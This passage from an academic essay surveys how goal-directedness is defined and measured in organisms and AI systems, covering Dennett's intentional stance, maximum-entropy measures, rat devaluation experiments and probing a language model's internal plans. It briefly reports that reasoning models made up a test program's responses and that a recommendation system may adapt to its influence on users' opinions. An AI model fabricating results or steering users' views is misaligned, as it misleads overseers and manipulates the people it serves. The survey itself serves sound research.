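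| Open-endedness | It changes what it can sense, what it can do, or what counts as success. | A system that only tunes its settings within a fixed range of options |

For López-Díaz and Gershenson, a system can have some of the relevant features and lack others, so these are not steps that every living thing goes through in order. Katla and colleagues (2025), for example, made tiny polymer sacs that grow and produce more sacs. A population of them may also pass on variations. López-Díaz and Gershenson still don't count them as agents, because nothing suggests that the sacs prepare for what is coming. On this account, reproduction with heredity would not be enough for agency.

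They propose a procedure for testing whether a system has closure. For the simplified cell, it would go roughly as follows:

1. State what the test is meant to explain, where the cell's boundary is and how long the test will last.
2. Identify the structures, such as the membrane and enzymes, that persist while faster processes go on around them.
3. Map which structures produce or repair which others, and record anything that comes from outside.
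4. Disrupt one structure, such as the lipid-making enzymes, and check that the effects match the map and don't just reflect general damage.
5. See whether the cell can restore or replace what the experimenter disrupted.
6. Repeat the test with other boundaries, timescales and kinds of disruption.

They also propose numerical measures. One of them, the Semantic Closure Index, concerns a system's "interpreters", the parts that connect a signal to a response. A bacterium's sugar receptor is an interpreter, because it connects the presence of sugar to a change in swimming. The experimenter gives each interpreter a weight for how much the system's survival depends on it, and calculates:

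index = (weight of the interpreters that the system maintains itself and that prove necessary for the response) ÷ (weight of all the interpreters)

Suppose a bacterium has three necessary interpreters, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If it maintains all three, the index is 10 ÷ 10, or 1. If the experimenter has to keep supplying the third, the index falls to 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8. A thermostat's metal strip connects temperature to heating, but the thermostat doesn't maintain the strip, so its index is 0.

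Their test for anticipation requires that knowing a system's internal states improves predictions of how well it will fare, and that disrupting those states makes it worse at acting to preserve itself. Both results are needed because a state that only helps with prediction might be a side effect, while one that only affects behaviour might belong to ordinary feedback.

López-Díaz and Gershenson suggest trying this on the slime mould *Physarum*, a single large cell that finds food without a nervous system. Experimenters could disturb the rhythmic changes in its calcium levels while leaving the chemical traces of food in place. If the mould then moved just as effectively, the rhythms would not be what lets it anticipate. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe the measures as preliminary, and their index depends heavily on where the experimenter draws the system's boundary. They recommend reporting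 the evidence for each constraint separately, because a single score could hide that the experimenter was supplying the one part the system could not do without.

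## Goals as the best prediction of behaviour

Daniel Dennett's criterion is how well we can predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance. We can apply it without knowing whether the system maintains itself, can reproduce or has a history of selection. A mule qualifies because we can predict which way it will run if we assume that it has noticed a wolf and wants to live. Swampman qualifies because we can predict that he will head for Davidson's house if we assume that he thinks he lives there and wants to go home.

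### Physics, design and desire

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. To predict a chess program's next move, someone taking the physical stance would calculate how charge moves through the computer's chips, which is possible only in principle. Someone taking the design stance would read the code and assume that the program works as intended. A human opponent usually takes the intentional stance. She assumes that the program knows the rules and wants to win, so she rightly expects it to capture a queen that she has left undefended.

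Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola and not some other path, as Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices*. Newton's laws predict the path, and adding a desire doesn't improve the prediction. Dennett regarded the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues attribute this to the thermostat having two descriptions that are about equally simple. We can say that it turns on the heating whenever the room is colder than the setting, or that it tries to keep the room close to the setting. The case for describing a system by its goal is much clearer for the neural network that proposes moves for the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts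 a lot.

Dennett insisted that the patterns we pick out in this way are real, even though defining goals by prediction seems to make them depend on who is doing the predicting. He imagined Martians who could predict, from physics alone, exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords would move as he ordered some shares. The stockbroker could have ordered the same shares with quite different movements and had the same effect on the market. Dennett argued that Martians who didn't see this would have missed something real. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he held that data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item. John Wentworth's account of the driftwood as "pieces chosen to fit" relies on much the same idea.

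Even when a system's behaviour shows a real pattern, some questions about its goals may have no answer. Two different sets of beliefs and desires might predict its behaviour equally well, and Dennett accepted that there might then be no further fact about which set was correct.

### Literal truth, bias or useful fiction

Biologists talk about goals in three settings. For each, Okasha asks whether the goals literally exist, reflect a human bias or are a useful fiction. One setting is the old debate about processes such as a tadpole's growth into a frog, and he leaves the question open there.

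Researchers also ask whether an animal's behaviour comes from something like beliefs and desires. Scrub jays put off hiding food while other birds are watching. Piping plovers pretend to have a broken wing to draw predators away from their young, and adjust the display to where the predator is. Okasha thinks that some animals probably do act on such states, since humans do and other animals have related nervous systems. But he also describes *Portia* spiders, which take long detours to reach their prey and seem to survey the ground before setting out. Experiments showed that a spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about the horizontal lines it can see, rather than planning the route.

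The spider is an awkward case for Dennett, because someone who assumed it was planning would have predicted its route quite well. He could reply that the rule predicts the route better, and also predicts where the spider will go if an experimenter puts misleading lines in its way. That seems right, but it means a discovery about spiders' eyesight can change whether the intentional stance is the best way to predict their behaviour.

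Dennett also denies that there is a sharp line between really having beliefs and behaving as if one had them. Okasha thinks he may well be right, and notes that there can still be clear cases on either side. No experiment on animals could detect any difference between a real believer and something that behaved like one in every possible test.

Evolutionary biologists use goals in a third way, describing the function of a behaviour as if it were the organism's goal. They may write that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha doesn't think the bees want this. He defends the fiction because it works only if the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits all evolved because they contributed to the same overall goal, its fitness.

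Some organisms lack this unity. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Most of the ant's other behaviour helps the ant to survive and reproduce, so a biologist who treated it as a single agent could not make sense of what it did. The fiction of a single agent works for most organisms and fails for this ant because the ant's behaviour serves conflicting goals, which is a good reason to think that the fiction reflects something real about organisms.

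### Agents and devices

Dennett didn't say exactly how much better a prediction has to be before we should credit a system with goals. Orseau and colleagues turned his idea into a calculation by comparing two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, while an "agent" chooses whatever best serves some goal. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

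probability that the system is an agent = A ÷ (A + D)

A is how probable the observed behaviour would be if the system were an agent, and D is how probable it would be if the system were a device.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device model predicts each move from the triangle's last move and what is in front of it. The agent model assumes that the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons. It computes the best moves from every square and predicts that the triangle will make them most of the time, with some mistakes. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each model assigned to the triangle's moves, so a lower number means a better prediction.

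| What the triangle did | Device model | Agent model |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed course for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the trip to the magenta balloon, the difference is about 6.85. The moves are therefore about e^6.85, or 940, times as probable under the agent model as under the device model, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is 99.9 per cent. The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is also classified as an agent's, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. For the triangle that changed course, Orseau and colleagues used an agent model that allows for occasional changes of mind. Without that allowance,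 the agent model's score was 92.1, and the triangle would have been classified as a device.

The random walk has a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device, although neither the device model nor the agent model predicts it well. The calculation only compares the two models, so a system can count as a device just because the agent model predicts its behaviour worse.

The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. When the triangle followed the walls, the device model predicted its movements much better than the agent model did, and Orseau and colleagues took this as typical of something that reacts without a purpose. But the agent model covered only the four balloons as possible goals, so it didn't include staying near the walls. An animal looking for something the observer hadn't thought of might look like a device for the same reason.

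The obvious remedy is to consider every goal that a computer program could specify and give simpler goals more weight. Orseau and colleagues discuss this, but it creates a difficulty if we treat devices the same way. One possible device is a program that works out the best way to reach a goal and then does it. This program is longer than the goal by only a fixed amount, so the agent explanation's advantage over the device explanation can never exceed that amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute their outputs, which would count against programs that have to plan.

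### A mouse and some cheese

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of classifying each system as an agent or a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it decides at random.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row with cheese at the left or right end, each equally likely. It can tell where the cheese is, and it moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8. To find how goal-directed it is with respect to the cheese:

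1. Give the outcomes values, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for not getting it.
2. For each average value that a mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This is where "maximum entropy" comes from, since entropy measures randomness. The aim is to assume nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does.
3. From these behaviours, choose the one that best predicts the actual mouse. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability that it gave to what the mouse did.
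4. Subtract the score of a prediction that gives every move the same probability.

In this example, all the behaviours in step 2 have the same form:

probability of moving toward the cheese = e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β)

The number β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. When β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and when β is large, it almost always moves toward the cheese. The best prediction for our mouse has β = ln 2, which gives a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + ½), or 0.8, that it moves toward the cheese. This prediction scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing scores ln ½, or about −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would be perfectly predictable, so its goal-directedness would be 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves.

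A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. Step 2 covers every level of success, including the worst, so β can be negative, and a very large negative β predicts this mouse perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's record is to be an accident. Over many trials, a mouse that never got the cheese would be as surprising as one that always did. They add that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. The unsigned version seems acceptable to me, since a mouse that reliably avoids cheese has a goal concerning cheese.

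If the cheese is behind glass, the mouse scores 0 whatever it does. It gets no cheese on either side, so all behaviours achieve the same average value. The most random of them is tossing a coin, so that is the only prediction left in step 3. Subtracting the score for random guessing then gives 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, on their measure, no system can be goal-directed toward an outcome it can't affect.

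### Missing cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such measures don't capture an objective property of the system. Several of their objections are variations on the mouse example.

In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a mouse has no cheese to find. Every way of moving is then equally good for getting cheese, so they say that wandering at random can't be distinguished from pursuing it, and that the definition makes everything goal-directed toward whatever it can't influence. The zero-influence result seems to answer this objection, because the mouse scores 0. They reply that 0 is also the highest score possible in this case, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. But the measure is meant to capture how much the goal helps predict behaviour, and a score of 0 means that it doesn't help at all.

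The missing cheese does cause a different problem. A hungry mouse might search every corner for cheese that isn't there, like Perry's person looking for the pin. It plainly has a goal, but it scores 0 for getting cheese because MacDermott and colleagues calculate from the mouse's real chances of success, not from its beliefs about them. Dennett can easily explain the search by the mouse's belief that there is cheese nearby. We could instead measure how directed the mouse is toward visiting the corners, but we would first have to guess that it was searching.

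Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move. They grant that the zero-influence result may already cover this case. The highest possible score for a single decision is the logarithm of the number of options, so a stone with only one option must score log 1 = 0.

They think it is less clear what to say if a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The mouse's choice still affects its route. MacDermott and colleagues state their result for systems whose decisions have no causal path to the outcome, so strictly speaking it may not apply here. But their proof depends only on every behaviour achieving the same average value. If all that counts is ending up in the black hole, this condition holds and the mouse scores 0. If we also valued arriving late, the mouse could score more, and it would make sense to ask whether it was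 trying to delay.

### The grain of a goal

It is much harder to say how specific a goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would still go for cheese that it could only eat later. Similarly, a tennis player who is trying to win might be trying to win by a certain margin. Swapping the cheese for other food is an easy way to test some of the mouse's possible goals, but there is always a more specific goal that fits everything the mouse has done so far.

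An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how this can affect their measure. In a small grid, an agent had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the area from one square to four, the best route led to the nearest part of it. The agent's score for reaching the area fell from 37.8 with one square to between 16.8 and 21.4 with more, because a larger target is easier to hit by accident. When they instead searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The goal of reaching only the nearest squares predicted the behaviour better than the goal of reaching any square in the area, even though the reward covered the whole area.

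The most specific goal a system could have would be to make exactly the moves it makes. That goal predicts any consistent behaviour perfectly, even a rock's if staying still counts as a choice. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring goals over outcomes that don't include the system's own actions. They say that measuring how directed a language model is toward the text it writes would therefore not be very informative.

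Their measure also can't separate goals that always occur together. Until the researchers moved the coin, the CoinRun agent would have looked about equally directed toward the coin and toward the end of the level. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their scores apply only to the circumstances of the measurement, and suggest that deliberately changing those circumstances might distinguish a system's true goals from those that coincide with them. A researcher could also look for the goal inside the system.

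### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation has two mice and one piece of cheese. If the mice are competing and one sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. The other mouse may be reasoning about the first in the same way. Each mouse then influences the other, and MacDermott and colleagues' type of model doesn't allow such loops. Game theorists have ways to analyse these cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

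This seriously limits anyone who wants to measure goals among many interacting AI agents. It is less of a problem for Dennett's approach, because we can predict a lot about a tennis match by assuming that both players want to win, without calculating anyone's best strategy. Rajcic and Søgaard say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent. They recommend observing AI agents in realistic simulations instead of trying to assign goals to them one by one.

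### Whether the choice of description is arbitrary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion by a more general argument. They start from four conditions for agency. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice that the observer has to make first:

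- **Boundary:** If someone is feeling their way with a stick, we could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- **Source of action:** Whether an action starts inside a system depends on which causes we include in our model of it.
- **Goal:** We can describe a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees as having the goal of doing so. We can also describe any system as perfectly pursuing a goal on which every outcome is equally good.
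- **Adaptation:** A thermostat changes what it does when the temperature changes, but it never changes its rule, so it is adaptive only if we count the first kind of change.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these choices a reference frame. They describe the choices as arbitrary and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a frame. Their argument is informal, and they leave a mathematical proof for later work.

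I think they are right that we have to make such choices, but that doesn't make every choice equally good. A train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but it is fixed once we choose the ground as our frame. Likewise, the mouse's score of 0.19 is fixed once we have specified the mouse, its moves and the cheese. Some frames also give better predictions than others. Abel and colleagues suggest Dennett's test of predictive power as one possible rule for choosing a frame. Anyone who adopts it has a reason to reject the broken thermostat's "goal", which predicts nothing more than "it is stuck at 20" does.

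Whether a system counts as an agent can still depend on where its boundary is drawn. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as something that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. This excludes a rock that happens to block a pipe, because the rock wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. It also excludes an ordinary thermostat, which would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

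That result fits the common intuition that the thermostat's goal comes from people. But MacDermott and colleagues object that the method requires someone to label some variables as "mechanisms", and that it can find an agent in a model with these labels but not in essentially the same model without them.

### How hard language models try

A system can fail to reach a goal because it isn't really pursuing it or because it isn't able to reach it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure doesn't separate these explanations, and a clumsy mouse that badly wants cheese may score no higher than a skilful one that is hardly interested. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

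goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model has to build the highest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are inaccurate, so it needs to take several. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers separately asked it to work out the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how high its towers would be if it made errors of that size when choosing blocks. Suppose that random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm and the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm. The actual towers are 1.5 cm higher than random pairs and the simulated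 towers are 2 cm higher, so the model's score is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75.

In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build the towers while the program sometimes changed their actions or distracted them with Wikipedia passages. They also had to do all of this without knowing the blocks' heights in advance. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks.

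Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, even though no task involved more than five blocks. They often took too few measurements to estimate each block's height well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. They seemed to fall slightly short when gathering information, but the gap was too small to be certain. Prompts that encouraged the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

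Someone who assumed these models would do their best would have been right about what they were trying to build but wrong about how carefully they would measure. This doesn't rule out the intentional stance, since the same is true of many people. These results may not hold for newer models. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models often made up the program's responses instead of waiting for them.

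It is also uncertain whether the shortfall shows a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues found that it differed from the general decline in models' performance on longer inputs. But keeping track of several subtasks at once may be a separate ability, which a model could lack while doing well on each subtask alone. The researchers also chose the goal in every task, so a low score could mean that a model was careless or that it was pursuing something else, and their formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

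## Goals as states that operate inside the system

Two systems can behave alike even though a goal guides only one of them. For example, one chess program might look ahead from the position on the board and pick a move that leads to checkmate, while another looks up each position in a huge table of the first program's moves. Someone taking the intentional stance would treat the two alike because they make the same moves. Realists about goals think that only the first has a goal, because it contains a state that represents checkmate and helps to select the move. On their view, whether a system has a goal depends on its mechanism, and behaviour is only evidence about that mechanism. Looking at the mechanism might also show whether a model that scores badly on Everitt and colleagues' measure is careless or is pursuing something else.

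### Spoiling the rat's food

Dickinson's test for habit can reveal such a state without anyone looking inside the animal. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them a second kind whether they pressed or not. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the food the lever had produced, and a control group an aversion to the other food. Finally, they let both groups press the lever without giving them any food.

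The rats that had come to dislike the lever's food pressed less than the control group, which had come to dislike the other food. Adams and Dickinson found this both when the rats had met the two foods on separate days and when the foods had alternated within each session. They needed this control because any food aversion might make a rat less inclined to press levers. Further tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference came from which food the rats disliked.

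The test delivered no food, so the rats could not learn directly that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that this food was unpleasant. A rat whose training had only strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and pressing would have had no reason to stop.

*Stimulus control of habits* describes rats that behaved in this second way. Researchers gave some of the rats an aversion to sucrose pellets. These rats pressed as much as the others while no pellets came, but pressed less once pressing produced pellets again. Their aversion made no difference to their pressing until they encountered the pellets again.

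In another version of the test, each rat has two actions that earn different foods. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats could eat one of the foods freely for an hour before choosing between the actions, again without reward. If a rat then avoids only the action that earned the food it has just eaten, tiredness alone can't explain its choice.

A follower of Dennett can accept all of this, since "it wants the food" and "it presses out of habit" predict different behaviour once the food is spoiled. Realists add that the two kinds of rat already differed before the food was spoiled. They seem right, because the rats learned nothing about the lever when they acquired the aversion, so whatever connected the lever to the food must have been there since training.

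### Learning what leads to reward

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that a system acts as an agent when it has learned to respond to an internal state because that state correlates with something in the world. A bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck whenever its visual system is in the state that red pellets cause. A thermostat's metal strip also responds to temperature, but the thermostat didn't learn to use it.

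Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that an image classifier meets Dretske's conditions too. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to label pictures of pandas by developing internal patterns that correlate with pandas. Its function is to classify images, as a heart's function is to pump, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal. Its answers don't affect which picture comes next, and its training corrected each answer separately.

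In reinforcement learning, a system's actions change the situation it faces next, and training favours the behaviour that earns the most reward over a whole series of actions. The system can therefore learn to take an action that earns no reward itself but makes a later reward possible. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and argues that reinforcement learners are agents because of it.

His example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. It estimates the value Q of each action, meaning the total reward it can expect to follow. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error:

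error = R + γQ(next action) − Q(this action)

R is the reward the system has just received, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that picking up a key scores nothing, opening a door with it scores 10 and ends the game, γ is 0.9 and all the estimates start at 0. If the system corrects half of each error, its first game raises the value of opening the door to 5. In the second game, the error for picking up the key is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5. The value of picking up the key therefore rises to 2.25, because doing so leads to opening the door.

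But DQN would fail the rats' test. If opening the door began to lose the system 10 points, the stored value of the key would still be positive, and the system would keep collecting it until repeated bad experiences had lowered the stored value of the door and then that of the key. Computer scientists call such a learner model-free, because it stores how good an action is but not what the action leads to. A model-based learner also stores that the key leads to the door, so it could stop collecting the key as soon as it learned that the door was bad. Researchers often use these two kinds of learner to explain the difference between habit and goal-directed action in animals.

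Butlin's standard for agency is lower than Dickinson's because it requires the system to have learned from consequences but not to represent them when it acts. Butlin also holds that having a goal requires a certain history of learning or selection, not just certain internal states, so Swampman, who has no history, would at first have no goals.

### Changing what an action does

Spoiling the food changes how good an outcome is. We can also change which outcome an action produces. *Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would respond to this second kind of change by adapting its policy, its rule for choosing actions.

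The main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of a row of three squares. It moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

- if it chooses right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- if it chooses left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

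If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, the mouse does better by choosing left. The same is true if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. A mouse that switches to left in both cases is choosing left because of where that choice leads. The change has to last long enough for the mouse to find out about it, since a mouse can't adapt if someone moves the cheese only once without its noticing.

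The same method can distinguish an end from a means. The experimenter could break the link between where the mouse goes and whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, reaching a particular square was only a means of getting the cheese. But the result depends on what we include in the model. If we leave out the cheese, reaching the right-hand square will look like the mouse's goal, which gives some support to the view that goals depend on the observer.

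A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually fails this test once its developers freeze the weights, just as the thermostat fails it on its own. If someone reverses a game's controls, so that the "right" button moves the character left, the frozen policy will keep pressing the same button and run the wrong way. But training with reversed controls would have produced a different policy, so the policy and its training together count as an agent, as do the thermostat and its design process.

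*Discovering Agents* treats it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But this idea raises the same difficulty as Worley's spoon. A spoon-maker would also have made a different spoon if soup behaved differently, so we need a reason not to count the spoon and its maker together as an agent whenever we ask about the spoon.

Including the process that made a system in the analysis seems to tell us more about the system's function than about its goal. Brightness guides the plankton under a lamp, and they don't adapt when it stops keeping them safe. If this lasted, natural selection would probably change their descendants, because the process as a whole responds to safety.

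Developers usually fix a language model's weights before people use it, but if a user tells the model that the controls are reversed, it may press the other button. *Discovering Agents* allows experimenters to tell humans about a change in the same way. A language model might therefore pass the paper's test for agency only when it can read about the change.

The definition can also reveal influence that a designer overlooked. Some researchers proposed rewarding a recommendation system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. *Discovering Agents* points out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If recommendations affected people's opinions differently, those clicks would be different, and so would the model and the recommendations. The system would therefore still be adapting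 to its influence on people.

### Goals that undo one another

A system could have several goals and plan well for each, but still achieve none of them. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that an agent also needs mechanisms that keep its representations consistent and its purposes unified.

Shea uses "outcome-directedness" for what we can judge from behaviour alone, and "goal-directedness" for behaviour that real internal representations produce. Realists need a separate requirement of coherence, because a system with one state that represents food and another that represents social status might not weigh them in a stable way. Those who follow Dennett don't need this requirement, because they can attribute beliefs and desires only to behaviour that already makes some sense as a whole.

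Shea gives the example of holding back at a buffet because his friends would think less of him if he gorged himself. If the importance he gave to food and to his friends' opinion kept changing, he might hold back at one moment and gorge himself at the next, losing the good opinion he had given up food to keep. Similarly, an AI agent instructed to keep backups and save disk space could make a backup every morning and delete it every afternoon, planning each step sensibly.

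He thinks the danger increases as a system's ways of choosing and controlling its behaviour become more complex. He doesn't require perfect coherence, which would exclude human beings, but he counts better mechanisms for achieving it as one way a system can be more of an agent.

This seems a good account of what makes something a single agent, but it is less clear that having a goal requires unity of purpose. The ant with a liver fluke lacks that unity, yet its foraging still seems aimed at food. A system with only one goal would also have little need for a mechanism to reconcile goals.

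### Tea that cools and people who add milk

Unlike the chess program that uses a table, the one that looks ahead evaluates moves it hasn't made. In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) propose that this kind of planning separates agents from processes that merely tend toward an end.

They use the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that describes systems as reducing the mismatch between what they expect and what they observe. The quantity that such a system reduces is its free energy:

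F = −log P(o | m) + KL[Q(s) || P(s | o, m)]

The first term measures how surprising an observation o is, given a model m of what causes what. In the second term, Q is the system's guess about the hidden state s of the world, and KL measures how far this guess is from the guess supported by the model and the observation.

Suppose someone sees steam rising from her tea. Before looking, she thought the tea was equally likely to be too hot or cool enough to drink. She expects steam 80 per cent of the time if it is too hot and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't. Steam therefore had a probability of 0.5, and the first term is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If she keeps her original estimate, the second term is 0.22 and F is about 0.92. If she raises her estimate that the tea is too hot to 80 per cent, the second term falls to zero and F falls to 0.69. She can also act on the tea to bring about what she wants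 to observe.

Beni and Friston say that the same mathematics can describe the tea itself as it cools. The tea follows a path of least action, roughly the path that minimises a certain quantity added up along the way. How fast it cools depends only on the present difference between its temperature and the room's. On their account, evolution likewise tends in a direction without representing what would happen if it did something else. Selection takes place among the organisms that exist now, even though evolution can look as if it had foresight.

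The tea drinker can compare actions before acting. She might add milk because she expects it to cool the tea, or take a small sip first to find out whether she needs to. Beni and Friston describe such choices in terms of expected free energy, which is how undesirable an action's outcomes are expected to be, minus the information the action is likely to provide. A sip might scald her tongue, but it reduces her uncertainty. They call a model that represents possible futures "temporally deep", and they think agency in the fuller sense requires one.

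This standard is demanding. A rat that presses a lever out of habit, or a worm that follows a scent, may not look ahead at all, and in that respect may be no different from the cooling tea. Beni and Friston can say that these animals have a more basic kind of goal-directedness, but they attribute that kind to the tea as well, so it doesn't distinguish the worm from the marble in the bowl.

It is also unclear whether the model is inside the system or only in a scientist's description of it. Beni and Friston write that planning systems "look as if they" evaluate the consequences of their choices, and they warn against treating features of their mathematical models as literal features of the systems being modeled. *Portia* spiders look as if they plan their detours, though experiments suggested that they follow a much simpler rule. Realists need evidence that a system's own states anticipate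 the future and affect what it does.

### Looking for a plan in a language model

Researchers can look for such states more easily in a neural network than in a spider, because they can record all of the network's internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. They gave the model a text description of a square grid, showing the walls, its own position and a goal square, and asked it to choose one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes.

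The model chose the best move less often in larger grids and denser mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions.

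They then trained probes, which are small separate networks, to extract information from the model's internal activity. One probe predicted what was in each square from activity at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent for a simpler linear probe. The better probe found 83 to 99 per cent of the goal squares, but it often labelled their neighbours as goals too. Its single best guess for the goal's position was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls. After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent.

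These maps could help to separate a mistaken belief from the lack of a goal, which MacDermott and colleagues' measure could not do for the mouse searching for missing cheese. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid. This is suggestive, but a slightly wrong map will sometimes make a bad move look good by accident. In most conditions, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map.

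Another probe tried to predict up to ten of the model's next moves all at once. The best version worked as follows:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move correct | 41.5% | 66.49% | 25% |
| First five moves all correct | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | About 0.1% |

Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a rough long-range plan toward the next step. They also checked whether the probe might be computing the route itself. A larger probe should then have done consistently better, but it did not. Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because routes often contain several moves in the same direction, and a probe could learn this from its training examples.

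Decoding a plan in this way proves that a system's internal activity contains information about its later moves, but not that the system contains a plan or uses the information. We can predict where a marble will roll from its position on the side of a bowl, but its position isn't a plan. Failing to decode a plan wouldn't prove there was none either, because the information might be in a form the probe can't read, as much of the map was for the linear probe.

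Researchers have to change a state to find out whether the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues took activity from a run in which the model or the goal was in a different place and copied it into the original run. In 456 attempts, copying it into any one of the three layers they tested never changed the chosen move. Copying it into all the layers at once changed the move, but only at the description of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so this doesn't identify a particular state that guides the model. Arghal and colleagues say establishing such causal links remains an open challenge.

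Even a perfect probe for the goal square's position wouldn't show whether the model is trying to reach it, because a model that had to avoid the square, or just describe the grid, would also need to represent that position. An experiment closer to spoiling the rat's food would be to keep the grid the same, tell the model to avoid the square, and look for internal states that change along with its moves.

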